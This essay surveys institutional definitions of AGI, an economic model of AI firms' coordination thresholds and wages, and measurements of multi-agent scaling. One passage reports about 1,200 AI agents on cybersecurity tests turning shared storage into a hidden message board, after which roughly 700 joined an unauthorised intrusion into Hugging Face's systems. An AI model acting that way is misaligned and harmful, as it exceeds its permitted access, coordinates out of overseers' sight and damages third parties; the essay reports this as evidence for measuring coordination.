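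Kalesha Bullard, also of DeepMind, described a formal model of such groups in her 2025 talk *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*. In a coalitional skill game, each agent has certain skills, and a group can do a task if its members together have all the skills the task requires. General intelligence must take more than covering the required skills. The programs in an app store cover many skills between them, but the store isn't generally intelligent, because it has no way to decide which programs a new problem needs and pass work between them.

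The patchwork hypothesis depends heavily on coordination. Tomašev and colleagues emphasise standard protocols that let agents find one another and exchange work. They think a network could become general gradually as it gains skills, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks.

The paper's main argument for expecting this is economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates a market for many specialised agents. That is a good argument that there will be many specialists, but it doesn't show that they will become general as a group before any single model does. The evidence on single models has also changed since the paper came out. The paper cites time horizons of less than three hours for most models, while press reports give 12 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

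A single agent with a search tool, a document reader and a way to run code now has every skill in the financial-report example. An evaluator could classify this as one agent with three tools or as a small patchwork, depending on what they count as part of the agent.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which predates today's agents, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a version of this idea called Comprehensive AI Services. Tomašev and colleagues summarise it as the view that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many modular services, each with a limited task, than from a single agent. One service might translate documents while another designs circuits. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can take on new kinds of work without any one service being able to do everything. Drexler's services do bounded jobs on request, whereas the members of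 a patchwork can be more independent and might buy skills from one another in a market.

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) restated the hypothesis in September 2026, writing that AGI may arrive "through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model". These societies also include people. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their view that even one agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. They also hold that how well a role is performed doesn't depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a mixed group fills it. Neely, a consultant on AI governance, agrees about the quality of the output but not about accountability, which he thinks must rest with a named person.

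*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, takes the idea further and argues that a single model can contain a "society of thought". When models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason in writing, they produce something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another. The paper reports that this debate helps explain the models' accuracy on hard problems, based on tests that deliberately strengthened it. The result is interesting, but "society" seems too strong a word, because the perspectives all come from one network reading one text, much as one person can argue with herself before making a decision.

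It would be harder to tell when a patchwork had become general than when a single model had, because there is no obvious system to test. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general, but they don't specify how many. An evaluator could test the whole network on the ten domains from Hendrycks and colleagues, but only if someone had noticed the network and could submit questions to it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people might not recognise such a network at once.

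### Are companies already general intelligences?

If a group of limited agents can be a general intelligence, a company seems to be one already. Evans and colleagues point out that a corporation or a state has its own legal standing and acts in ways that no member fully controls. Their much older example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They consider the system functionally more intelligent than the scribe. But a definition of AGI that included every such system would be useless, because it would mean that AGI arrived thousands of years ago.

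A traditional company isn't *artificial* general intelligence, because its general intelligence comes from its staff. Without them, its computers would sit idle. This distinction is harder to apply to organisations that use AI agents, since most of them will be mixtures of people and AI for some time.

Tomašev and colleagues admit that including people may make patchwork AGI trivial to achieve. They propose that a group of people and AI agents still counts, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and people only do narrow or physical tasks for them. The AI-run shop in San Francisco had roughly this structure, since the AI managed human staff. A company whose human director gave assignments to 10,000 agents would not qualify, although it might accomplish far more. The rule depends on who is in charge, which is important for safety but is a poor guide to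 how capable the AI is.

Another way to separate the AI's contribution is to measure how well the organisation performs without people. Genewein and colleagues consider calling an AI superintelligent if adding a large group of humans makes virtually no difference to its performance. They decide against it, partly because this standard could be much harder to meet than beating an organisation. People can use AI to amplify their own abilities, so they might keep improving the results long after the AI had overtaken any purely human group. A weaker version would still be useful for mixed organisations, where an evaluator could report results with and without human help, along with the hours people worked.

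Replying that AI groups are faster than companies and easier to copy doesn't answer the objection, because a company that works slowly and can't copy its staff can still solve a very wide range of problems. These advantages are still good reasons to expect AI organisations to have larger effects than human ones. An AI's owner can copy both its code and its memory, while a company can't duplicate its best engineer and her ten years of experience. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so a large organisation would need fewer layers of management.

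An evaluator can only test something that can accept an assignment and deliver a result, as a company can. Markets coordinate the decisions of millions of people through prices, often better than a planner could, but nobody can ask a market to write a legal brief and then correct it.

Most of the objection is probably worth accepting. A company can reasonably be called a general intelligence, though not an artificial one, so it is sensible to compare AI with companies.

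### AGI or superintelligence?

Someone who accepts that comparison may still think "AGI" is the wrong name for AI that does better than a large organisation. Bostrom, Ngo, and Genewein and colleagues all call such AI superintelligence.

| Proposal | What is judged | Human standard | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | An AI running any number of copies | Most experts, each with time *t* | *t*-AGI |
| Ngo, for groups | The same | All 8 billion people working together for a year | Superintelligence |
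| Bostrom | Many smaller intellects working as one system | Far beyond any existing mind or group | Collective superintelligence |
| OpenAI, level 5 | AI of any form | An organisation of unspecified size | "Organizations" |
| Amodei | Millions of copies of a model | A Nobel Prize winner, for each copy | Powerful AI |
| Tomašev and colleagues | A network of agents | Any task people routinely perform | Patchwork AGI |
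| Genewein and colleagues | One system, possibly with millions of instances | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Superintelligence (ASI) |

Part of this disagreement is purely verbal. Tomašev and colleagues require a group of AI systems to do only what individual people do, while Genewein and colleagues compare AI with a group of people. The same network could therefore be a patchwork AGI and fall well short of superintelligence without contradicting either paper, and Matija Franklin co-wrote both.

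A writer can also start using the term differently without changing their opinion of the technology. Blaise Agüera y Arcas announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, but three years later he co-wrote an essay on how it may arrive. The essay probably follows current usage, since he thinks many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

Some institutional thresholds fall short of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues accept that an AI at expert level across many subjects would fall between their definitions of AGI and ASI, a range they leave unnamed. AI that could do all the work of a 50-person accounting firm might fall there too. It would satisfy one reading of OpenAI's level 5 but could do far less than a research field does in a decade.

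Other parts of the dispute are about facts that renaming the thresholds wouldn't settle, such as how long AI would take to get from matching a person to outperforming an organisation. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence. If they are right, an AI that passes a parity test needs only enough chips to pass an institutional one, so both kinds of definition would be met at almost the same time. They could be met years apart if the copies keep making the same mistakes and interfere with one another's work.

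AI could also meet the institutional definition first, if a network of specialist agents learned to run a large company while every member still failed the tests for an educated adult. The order depends on how much a group gains from each additional agent, which Imas, Koh and Legg treat as separate from the skill of any one agent.

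## The coordination threshold: when organisations of AI agents outgrow human ones

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas and colleagues model how much a group gains from each additional agent, probably the most explicit version of an institutional threshold so far. In their model, people and AI agents join competing firms, and each worker has two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at productive tasks such as coding. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows. Once AI agents score above 1 for coordination, a larger firm of agents always produces more per agent, so there is no size at which it should stop growing.

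In a companion essay, *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that coordination thresholds, not only AI skills, trigger economic transformation. They think this helps explain why AI has improved so much on tests while the economy has changed so little.

### Why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone

The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone, if firms can organise work more cheaply than individuals trading with one another. The usual answer is that people in a larger firm can divide the work more finely, but each of them has more colleagues to coordinate with. Two people building software can both keep the whole design in mind, but twenty people in several teams spend more time in meetings, lose details when they hand work from one team to another, and start to pursue their own team's goals.

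Copies of an AI model might avoid some of these problems. They have identical weights (the numbers a network learns in training), so one copy can pass another an entire codebase or chain of reasoning without summarising it. They also have no careers to protect. But today's agent teams still often lose context when they hand over work.

Imas and colleagues give the 14 people in their toy economy these scores:

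| Role | Number | Coding | Writing | Coordination | Competence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |

A firm's competence, *L*, is the harmonic mean of its workers' average coding score and average writing score:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8, despite scoring 9 for coding.

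Output per worker also depends on the size of the firm. If *F* is total output and *m* is the number of workers, who can be people or copies of an AI, then

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{\varphi m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{y_*} \times \frac{1}{1+m}$$

where *y*\* is the workers' average coordination score and φ is 7/4. The exponential term represents the division of labour. It is 2.4 for a firm of one and 4.5 for a firm of six, but it never exceeds 5.75, so this benefit soon runs out. The next term represents workers building on what their colleagues have done, and the last one represents their attention being split among more people.

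Those last two terms combine into (1 + *m*) to the power of (*y*\* − 1), which shrinks as the firm grows if *y*\* is below 1. For coders and writers, who score 0.75, the combined term is 0.61 in a firm of six and 0.47 in a firm of twenty. Multiplying by the division of labour gives 2.76 for the firm of six and 2.47 for the firm of twenty, so the smaller firm gets more from each worker.

To find the best size, take the logarithm of output per worker and find where its rate of change is zero:

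$$\frac{\varphi}{(1+m)^2} - \frac{1-y_*}{1+m} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m^* = \frac{\varphi}{1-y_*} - 1$$

| Average coordination (*y*\*) | Best firm size (*m*\*) | Output per worker at that size, as a multiple of competence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.97 | About 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |

Doubling every worker's skills doubles the firm's output but doesn't change its best size, because competence isn't in the formula for that size. Better coordination does increase the best size, and the increase is very rapid as the coordination score approaches 1. Output per worker grows much more slowly. Raising the score from 0.90 to 0.99 makes the best size more than ten times as large, but each worker produces only about 38% more.

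When *y*\* is above 1, there is no best firm size. Because 1 − *y*\* is negative, the rate of change is positive at every size, so each additional worker raises average output. When *y*\* is exactly 1, output per worker approaches 5.75 times competence as the firm grows but never reaches it.

Firms that mix people and AI can also grow through feedback. If the AI coordinates better than people do, a growing firm benefits from replacing some of its people with AI. The replacement raises the firm's average coordination score and therefore its best size, so it grows again. If people still coordinate better, replacing them lowers the average and slows the growth.

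### How a human team beats a higher-scoring AI

A firm of three coders and three writers averages 5 at each task, which gives it a competence of 5. Its output per worker is 13.8, compared with 5.0 in a firm of six coders. The coders' wage rises from 1.49 to 4.13, even though they are no better at coding. Imas and colleagues call this gain from combining complementary people "mosaic intelligence".

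An AI that scores 3 at both tasks beats each of the 14 people working alone, but not the mixed human team. If its coordination score is 0.78, the human average, the best firm has seven copies, which produce only 8.8 units each. To match the team's output per worker, the AI would need to score about 4.7 at both tasks.

A company also considers cost. In the example, running one copy of the AI costs 1, while a person will accept any wage above 0.25, the value of not working in this economy. An AI that scores 12 at both tasks produces 35.2 units per copy, far more than each person in the best human team produces. But each unit costs 0.028, compared with 0.018 for a human team on the lowest acceptable wage. People keep their jobs in most of the paper's scenarios partly because they can be much cheaper than computing power.

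新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese press article on the research, reports some experimental evidence for mosaic intelligence. According to the article, the team tested 100 people in six areas, including mathematics, verbal reasoning and economics. A person's score in one area hardly predicted their scores in the others, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

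The first of these results is surprising because intelligence researchers have found for a century that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. The participants may have been unusually similar in general ability, which would hide that pattern. If the researchers combined scores from separate tests instead of having the pairs work together, the 32% also leaves out the time people lose explaining things to each other.

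AI companies might also build mosaics. The paper's economy has only one type of AI, but a real company can use one model for coding and another for writing. Two AI models with the coders' and writers' scores would together reach a competence of 5, just as the people do. The human advantage would then depend on cost and coordination. Tomašev and colleagues expect a market of specialised agents to develop roughly this way, so assuming a single AI probably makes human teams look safer than they are.

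### Four kinds of AI, and what they do to wages

Imas and colleagues divide advanced AI into four regimes according to its competence and coordination. For an AI that is equally good at coding and writing, the boundaries in the example are:

| Regime | Score at both tasks | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | From 1.69 to 9 | At least 0.78 but below 1 |
| Supercompetent AI | Above 9 | No higher than 1 |
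| Supercooperative AI | No higher than 9 | Above 1 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Above 9 | Above 1 |

Minimal AGI is a parity definition because its thresholds, 1.69 and 0.78, are the averages for the 14 people when each works alone. A supercompetent AI is better than every person at both tasks. A supercooperative AI meets a kind of institutional threshold, even though each copy may be no better at coding and writing than the average person.

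Firms can sell in two markets. In the deep market, buyers will take any amount at a price of 0.3. In the niche market, the price falls as output rises and reaches zero at 200 units. The results below are for one AI in each regime, with wages given as multiples of the cost of running one copy.

| | AI's task score | AI's coordination | Best all-AI firm | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People with jobs |
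|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | | | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 copies | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 7 copies | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | No limit | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

With minimal AGI, nobody loses a job, but specialists' wages fall by 30% and coordinators' by 46%. People are still productive, but their wages fall because they are no longer scarce. Before AI, the economy had only 12 specialists, who could produce far less than buyers wanted. Companies can now rent as many copies of the AI as they like, so output grows until the price drops from 0.3 to 0.2, the AI's cost per unit.

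Supercompetent AI lowers the price further and reverses the pay ranking. The specialists now work in human teams that serve the niche market, while the coordinators work with AI. A coordinator has only a twelfth of the AI's task skill, which is worth 0.08. Her better coordination adds another 0.39 by raising the output of every AI copy in the firm. 新智元 correctly says that coordinators overtake everyone else, but they still earn 80% less than before AI.

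Coordinators lose that advantage when the AI is supercooperative. About half of them are out of work, and a single giant AI firm supplies almost all of the deep market. Specialists stay employed in the niche market, which has too few buyers for AI firms to grow without limit. Specialists also keep their jobs under ASI, but their wage is only 8% above what they would get by not working. Imas and colleagues stress that this result applies to AI that has just become superintelligent, not to anything stronger.

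The price of what the firms make falls almost as much as specialists' pay does, so specialists can still buy about as much of it as before. Before AI, a specialist's wage of 4.15 bought about 14 units at a price of 0.3. Under supercompetent AI, a wage of 0.39 still buys about 14. But real specialists also have to pay for things AI doesn't make cheaper, such as land, so they could still become poorer.

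Human wages need not fall steadily as AI improves. Imas and colleagues separate the direct effect of better technology from the effect of firms changing their size and staff. In one of their simulations, firms grow as AI improves, so good human coordinators become more valuable at first and their wages rise. Their wages then fall as AI improves further. If firms had kept the same size and staff, those wages would have fallen throughout.

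The general version of the model defines the regimes somewhat differently. In that version, an AI is minimal AGI if some mix of people could have the same skills and coordination on average, and superintelligent if it is better than every such mix. A mix of the 14 people that averaged 1.69 on both tasks would score about 0.93 for coordination, so the example's minimal AGI, at 0.78, doesn't meet the general definition. An AI with task scores of 12 and a coordination score of 0.98 would be superintelligent under the general definition but only supercompetent in the example. Anyone who says AI has reached one of these regimes therefore needs to specify which version they mean.

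### Human firms can lose before AI reaches the threshold

The high employment in the table depends on people accepting wages as low as a quarter of the cost of running an AI. When Imas and colleagues raise the lowest acceptable wage to 1, equal to that cost, people start to lose their jobs while the AI's coordination score is still below 1.

In one case, the AI's coordination is fixed at 0.96 while its scores at both tasks rise gradually from 3 to 3.4. A single mixed firm serves the niche market. It employs the equivalent of 4.6 specialists at first, 2.4 when the AI's scores reach 3.15, and none at about 3.3. People lose their jobs gradually because the firm can replace a few of them at a time.

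In the other case, the AI scores 4 at both tasks, and its coordination slowly improves from 0.80. At 0.85, the specialists all work in human-only firms. Just past that point, firms of about 11 AI copies can produce more cheaply than the human firms, which all close at once, and specialist employment drops from 12 to zero. Employment figures would show hardly any warning, though wages would have been falling towards 1 beforehand.

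This second case matters for the definition of AGI. If the standard is doing an organisation's work at least as cheaply as the organisation does, AI meets it at a coordination score of 0.85. The size of an AI firm stops having a limit only when the score crosses 1. AI firms with fewer than a dozen members, nothing like a country of geniuses, could take all of people's jobs.

### How sharp is the threshold at 1?

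An AI can also have a coordination score above 1 and still be worse than a small human team. Suppose its task score is 1.69, and it has to match a team of three coders and three writers that produces 13.8 units per worker. With a coordination score of 1.60, as in the supercooperative example, three copies are enough. With a score of 1.05, it takes more than a thousand copies, and with 1.01, more than a quadrillion. Just above the threshold, returns increase with size, but far too weakly to matter to any company that could exist.

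Raising the score from just below 1 to just above 1 makes a similarly small difference. In a firm of 1,000 copies, each copy produces only about 1.4% more with a score of 1.001 than with 0.999. At 0.999, the best size for an AI firm is already 1,749 copies, so large firms would appear well before the threshold.

The sharp change depends on assuming an unlimited market. Imas and colleagues prove that as a market grows without bound, each firm's share of it shrinks to nothing if the AI's coordination score is below 1. If the score is above 1, almost all the output comes from firms as large as the market. They don't claim a sudden jump in a market of limited size. The closure of human firms at a score of 0.85 better supports their suggestion that an improvement too small for any benchmark to detect could reorganise an economy.

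Regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts could also prevent a giant firm from forming, according to Imas and colleagues. In the model, a copy costs 1 no matter how many a firm rents, but a real company trying to rent millions more would probably run short of chips or push up their price.

Giant firms may later shrink. As coordination improves further, each copy produces more, so a company needs fewer copies to supply every buyer. In the paper's simulations with limited markets, firm size peaks after AI passes the threshold and then falls, though output keeps rising.

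The model is probably too optimistic about prices. In it, even a firm that supplies a whole market makes no profit, because a rival could offer to replace it at any time. A real company in that position might have exclusive data or long customer contracts that would let it charge much more than its costs. The same improvement in coordination could then make its owners rich without making its products nearly free.

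### Can one number measure coordination?

Imas and colleagues call their formula for output "a little 'ad hoc'", and it doesn't describe existing companies well. People who score 0.75 for coordination do best in firms of six, but many real companies employ thousands. The best size would be 1,000 only if the average score were about 0.998. Real people may coordinate much better than those in the example, but a more likely explanation is that the formula leaves out hierarchy. A few good managers can make a large company work, but in the formula, adding two coordinators to a thousand specialists would barely change the average score.

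The general version of the model doesn't depend on this formula or the value 7/4. It assumes only that, in very large firms, output grows roughly in proportion to the number of workers raised to some power, and the threshold is where that power equals 1. This makes the threshold more robust but harder to test, because experiments can use only a limited number of agents. Someone who measured a power of 1.02 with a hundred agents would have to assume that it stayed above 1 with a million.

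No standard benchmark yet measures coordination directly. Imas and colleagues propose testing how output grows with the number of identical AI copies while computing power per copy stays the same. They interpret existing experiments as putting the exponent for this growth between 0.48 and 0.68 for current AI teams. Under the example's formula, the best team size would then be between two and five copies. Current AI would also fall below the 0.78 required for minimal AGI in the example, however well it codes.

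That estimate measures how much a team produces but not how soon it finishes. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that it probably understates the value of AI teams, since saving time is one of the main reasons to use many agents. A company might be willing to run 100 copies that do the work of 20 if the result arrives tomorrow instead of next month.

A single score also combines abilities that agents can have separately, such as coordinating and producing useful work. Imas and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents discovered a shared storage area, turned it into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because this was not their assigned work, a test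 that measured only useful output would have given them a low score and missed their ability to coordinate on a large scale.

新智元 quotes a favourable reaction from Sol Messing, who works on evaluation at Google DeepMind, where the paper's authors also work. Messing thinks the paper changes the question from whether AI can pass the bar exam to whether it can run a law firm. Messing also points out that current models have frozen weights, so agents can't keep learning on the job, and that giving them more and more text only confuses them. If so, an agent's coordination score could depend on how long a project lasts. A team that works well for an afternoon might work badly over a year because its members never learn one another's habits.

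### Does the evidence from companies fit?

Imas and colleagues say repeatedly that their results are scenarios, not forecasts, but they compare them with early evidence that start-ups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than similar companies of the same age. They see this as consistent with the model, in which AI that is skilled but poor at coordinating can lead to smaller firms.

The figure is a poor measure of firm size in the model's sense, which counts AI copies as well as people. By that definition, a start-up with 15 employees and 200 agents is larger than one with 20 employees and none. Imas and colleagues recommend that future surveys record both staff and rented computing power, which would make a proper test possible. The share of managers at the same start-ups is also about 15% lower than at their peers, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which skilled AI makes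 human coordinators relatively more valuable. Perhaps the remaining managers do more, or ordinary employees now direct the agents.

The evidence on wages is also mixed. In a November 2026 post, Imas predicted that AI's effects would probably appear in wages before employment or market structure. But in the studies the paper cites, employment of junior workers in exposed occupations fell by 7.7% to 19%, while starting wages fell by 4.2%. Senior workers' pay and employment held steady or rose.

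These figures suggest a problem with using the model to predict the order of events, although they come from different studies and so don't prove that jobs were lost before wages fell. Wages in the model adjust at once, whereas real employers often find it easier to stop hiring than to cut pay. An economist who waited for wages to fall before concluding that AI was reorganising the economy could therefore notice too late.

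## What adding more agents has been measured to gain

In the model by Imas and colleagues, AI firms have no natural size limit once the agents' coordination score passes 1, because doubling the number of copies then more than doubles the output. Researchers have started to measure what real groups of agents gain from extra members. The gains depend heavily on the task and on what the researchers hold equal when they compare a group with a single agent.

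### What to hold equal

Suppose one agent spends 40 hours writing a program. Ten agents working four hours each would use the same total computing power, so if they write a better program, dividing the work must have helped. If the ten agents instead work 40 hours each, they take the same wall-clock time (the time from start to finish) as the single agent but use ten times the computing power, and they might do better for that reason alone.

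The fair comparison depends on the question being asked. A company with a fixed budget needs a comparison at equal computing power, while a company with a deadline and plenty of money needs one at equal time. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, a 2025 paper, recommends tracking how performance relative to resources changes as a group grows. Most institutional thresholds set no limit on resources, so the equal-time comparison fits them better.

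*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven popular frameworks for running groups of agents and reported failure rates from 41% to 86.7%. These are some of the most quoted figures on the subject, and Imas and colleagues cite them as evidence that AI agents coordinate badly. But the rates include failures from every cause, come from benchmarks of differing difficulty, and are not compared with single-agent results. A group that fails 60% of the time would be impressive if a single agent failed 90% of the time on the same tasks. The study also used much older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.

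The study by Cemri and colleagues is more useful as a description of how groups fail. It identifies 14 kinds of failure and sorts them into flaws in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the work. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers 3,211 failed runs and attributes them less to an agent's first mistake than to the group's failure to repair it, check it or agree on an answer. Groups of seven produced more than their share of contributions that added little.

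### Dividing a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tools and instructions, and had them work alone or in teams of up to four. A team had no more reasoning steps in total than a single agent, so each member got fewer.

The teams took four forms. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers together. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In decentralised teams, all the agents discussed the problem with one another. Hybrid teams combined a lead agent with some direct discussion.

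| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team's change | Worst team's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so a 70% loss in Minecraft means the success rate fell from 57% to 17%. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied so much that this average would be a poor guide to any particular task. The small differences in the two computing tasks may be due to chance, since each configuration attempted only 20 problems.

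The records of individual runs help explain why the results for finance and Minecraft differed so much. In finance, one agent could search regulatory news, another could read company filings, and a third could assess the effects on operations, all without waiting for one another. The lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and didn't search widely enough.

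One Minecraft task was to craft a stone wall. A single agent did this in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and making the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Only the third agent was needed, because the recipe took no time to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about a task that was too small to be worth dividing.

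Work therefore divides well if the parts can be done separately and the results combined with little effort. The difficulty of the work seems to matter less. Kim and colleagues scored financial analysis and the Minecraft tasks almost equally for complexity, at 0.41 and 0.42, yet using teams greatly improved results on financial analysis and made them much worse on the Minecraft tasks.

Groups also suit short problems with a single answer, because the agents can outvote a member that makes a mistake. Kim and colleagues mention earlier results in which five agents reached 89% on a set of short programming exercises. Voting helps much less in a long project, where an early mistake changes the situation that every agent works from afterwards.

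Kim and colleagues also suggest that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, since there is less left to gain. I'd treat that as a rough rule at best. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on office work, even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and six benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of a high score from that of the kind of task. If the rule is roughly right, better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, and teams will mainly help with work that is still too hard for one agent.

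### Do teams multiply errors?

In the same paper, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, which failed 53.4% of the time on average. The paper's often-quoted finding that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times therefore doesn't mean that they fail 17 times as often.

The 17.2 figure is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The estimate falls to 4.4 when a lead agent checks results before combining them. But this measure didn't reliably predict which teams would do well once Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors, such as efficiency. Checking probably helps, but the figure is weak evidence that large groups of agents will fail because of their own mistakes.

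The evidence that communication adds overhead is more solid. Kim and colleagues report that teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, to match a single agent's performance. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports similar overhead in app development. The number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups, while the total kept growing. Those figures measure only token use, so a larger group could still be worthwhile if it built a better app.

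### More agents or longer thinking

A company with more computing power can use it to run more agents or to let one agent think for longer. Models that write out their reasoning usually do better when they write more of it. The philosopher Toby Ord compared these two options in *Swarm scaling*, a September 2026 post. Imas and colleagues summarise his result as showing that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of extending a single agent's reasoning.

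Suppose "half" means that doubling the length of one agent's reasoning adds ten points to its score, while doubling the number of agents adds five. Four agents would then do as well as one agent that thinks twice as long, and 100 agents as well as one that thinks ten times as long. In general, *n* agents would match one agent that thinks √*n* times as long. Having one agent think ten times as long takes far less compute than running 100 agents, so the single agent is the better choice on a fixed compute budget.

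The single agent also takes ten times as long to finish. Buying more chips lets people run more agents, but it can't speed up a single agent in the same way, because a model writes its reasoning one token after another. If the answer is needed this afternoon, running 100 agents may be the only option, even if that is inefficient.

Ord also acknowledges that the comparison may unfairly favour long reasoning. The usual measurements stop before a model fills its context window, which is a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the window is full, the system has to condense its earlier reasoning and loses some of it. Ord guesses that further reasoning then helps somewhat less. Groups of agents could therefore compare better with long reasoning on the very long projects that organisations take on than on the short problems in most tests.

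### From one agent to 1,024

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested much larger groups of agents and gave each group the same amount of time instead of the same computing power. Agensh is a harness from Microsoft Research that runs many agents without a leader. Each agent chooses a piece of work, announces it to the others, does it, tests it and merges it into a shared codebase. Agents also record what they learn in a shared log, including ideas that didn't work, so that others don't repeat those.

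The agents, all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, had six hours to rebuild a large piece of software from scratch. They could run the original program to see how it behaved, but couldn't read its code or use the internet. Zhan and colleagues chose the five hardest of the 200 tasks in the ProgramBench benchmark, including FFmpeg, which processes video, and pandoc, which converts documents between formats. The score is the percentage of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passes.

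The mean score on the five programs rose from 19.31% with one agent to 20.68% with eight, 26.52% with 32 and 28.78% with 128. On pandoc alone, it rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024. Going from 1 to 128 agents takes seven doublings, so the average gain per doubling on the five programs was

$$\frac{28.78 - 19.31}{\log_2 128} = \frac{9.47}{7} \approx 1.35 \text{ percentage points}$$

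The gains were uneven along the way.

| Program and group sizes | Doublings | Total gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five programs, 1 to 8 agents | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Five programs, 8 to 32 agents | 2 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Five programs, 32 to 128 agents | 2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Pandoc, 1 to 128 agents | 7 | 17.1 | 2.4 |
| Pandoc, 128 to 1,024 agents | 3 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Each doubling needs as many new agents as the group already has, so a steady gain per doubling soon requires very large groups. At 1.35 points per doubling, a group would need nearly seven million agents to pass half the tests on the five programs. The gain per doubling could easily rise or fall long before then, so this figure isn't a forecast. But it suggests that a better model or a better way of organising the agents would produce a working copy of FFmpeg with fewer resources than a larger group would.

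Each doubling of the number of agents raised the mean score by about 6% in relative terms, whereas a coordination score above 1 would require each doubling to more than double output in very large groups. Test scores and output aren't directly comparable, because a test score can't go above 100% and the last tests a program passes are probably harder than the first. A program's value may also jump at some point, since a document converter that fails half its tests could be almost useless.

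The larger groups also had much more computing power. Zhan and colleagues started the agents one at a time to stop them from all claiming the same work, so the last of the 1,024 joined about an hour and three-quarters into the run. Even with the staggered starts, the group had about 800 times as much total working time as the single agent, and it scored 1.6 times as high.

A single agent would have to work for about four weeks to use as much computing power as the 128-agent group. Zhan and colleagues report no such run, and it might not have gone well, because their single agent could rarely keep going for even six hours without being prompted to look for more to do. They also report no run in which 128 agents worked without communicating, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from cooperation. They don't mention repeating any runs, so the small difference between one agent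 and eight could be chance.

The 128-agent group was clearly faster, however. On pandoc, it passed more than 30% of the tests within half an hour, when only about 60 of its agents had started. The group of 32 took an hour to get that far, and the group of eight took an hour and a half. The single agent still hadn't reached 30% after two hours.

The agents also developed roles that nobody had assigned. In the group of 128, some chose reviewers with relevant experience and went back to them later. In the group of 1,024, several agents specialised in merging other agents' code. An agent with finished work would contact a few of them and hand it to the first one that replied. Genewein and colleagues describe specialisation in AI groups as often superficial. These examples suggest that it can go further, but they are selected examples, and Zhan and colleagues didn't measure how much the roles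 improved the score. The experiment also can't test the patchwork hypothesis, in which agents with different skills become general together, because every agent was a copy of one model.

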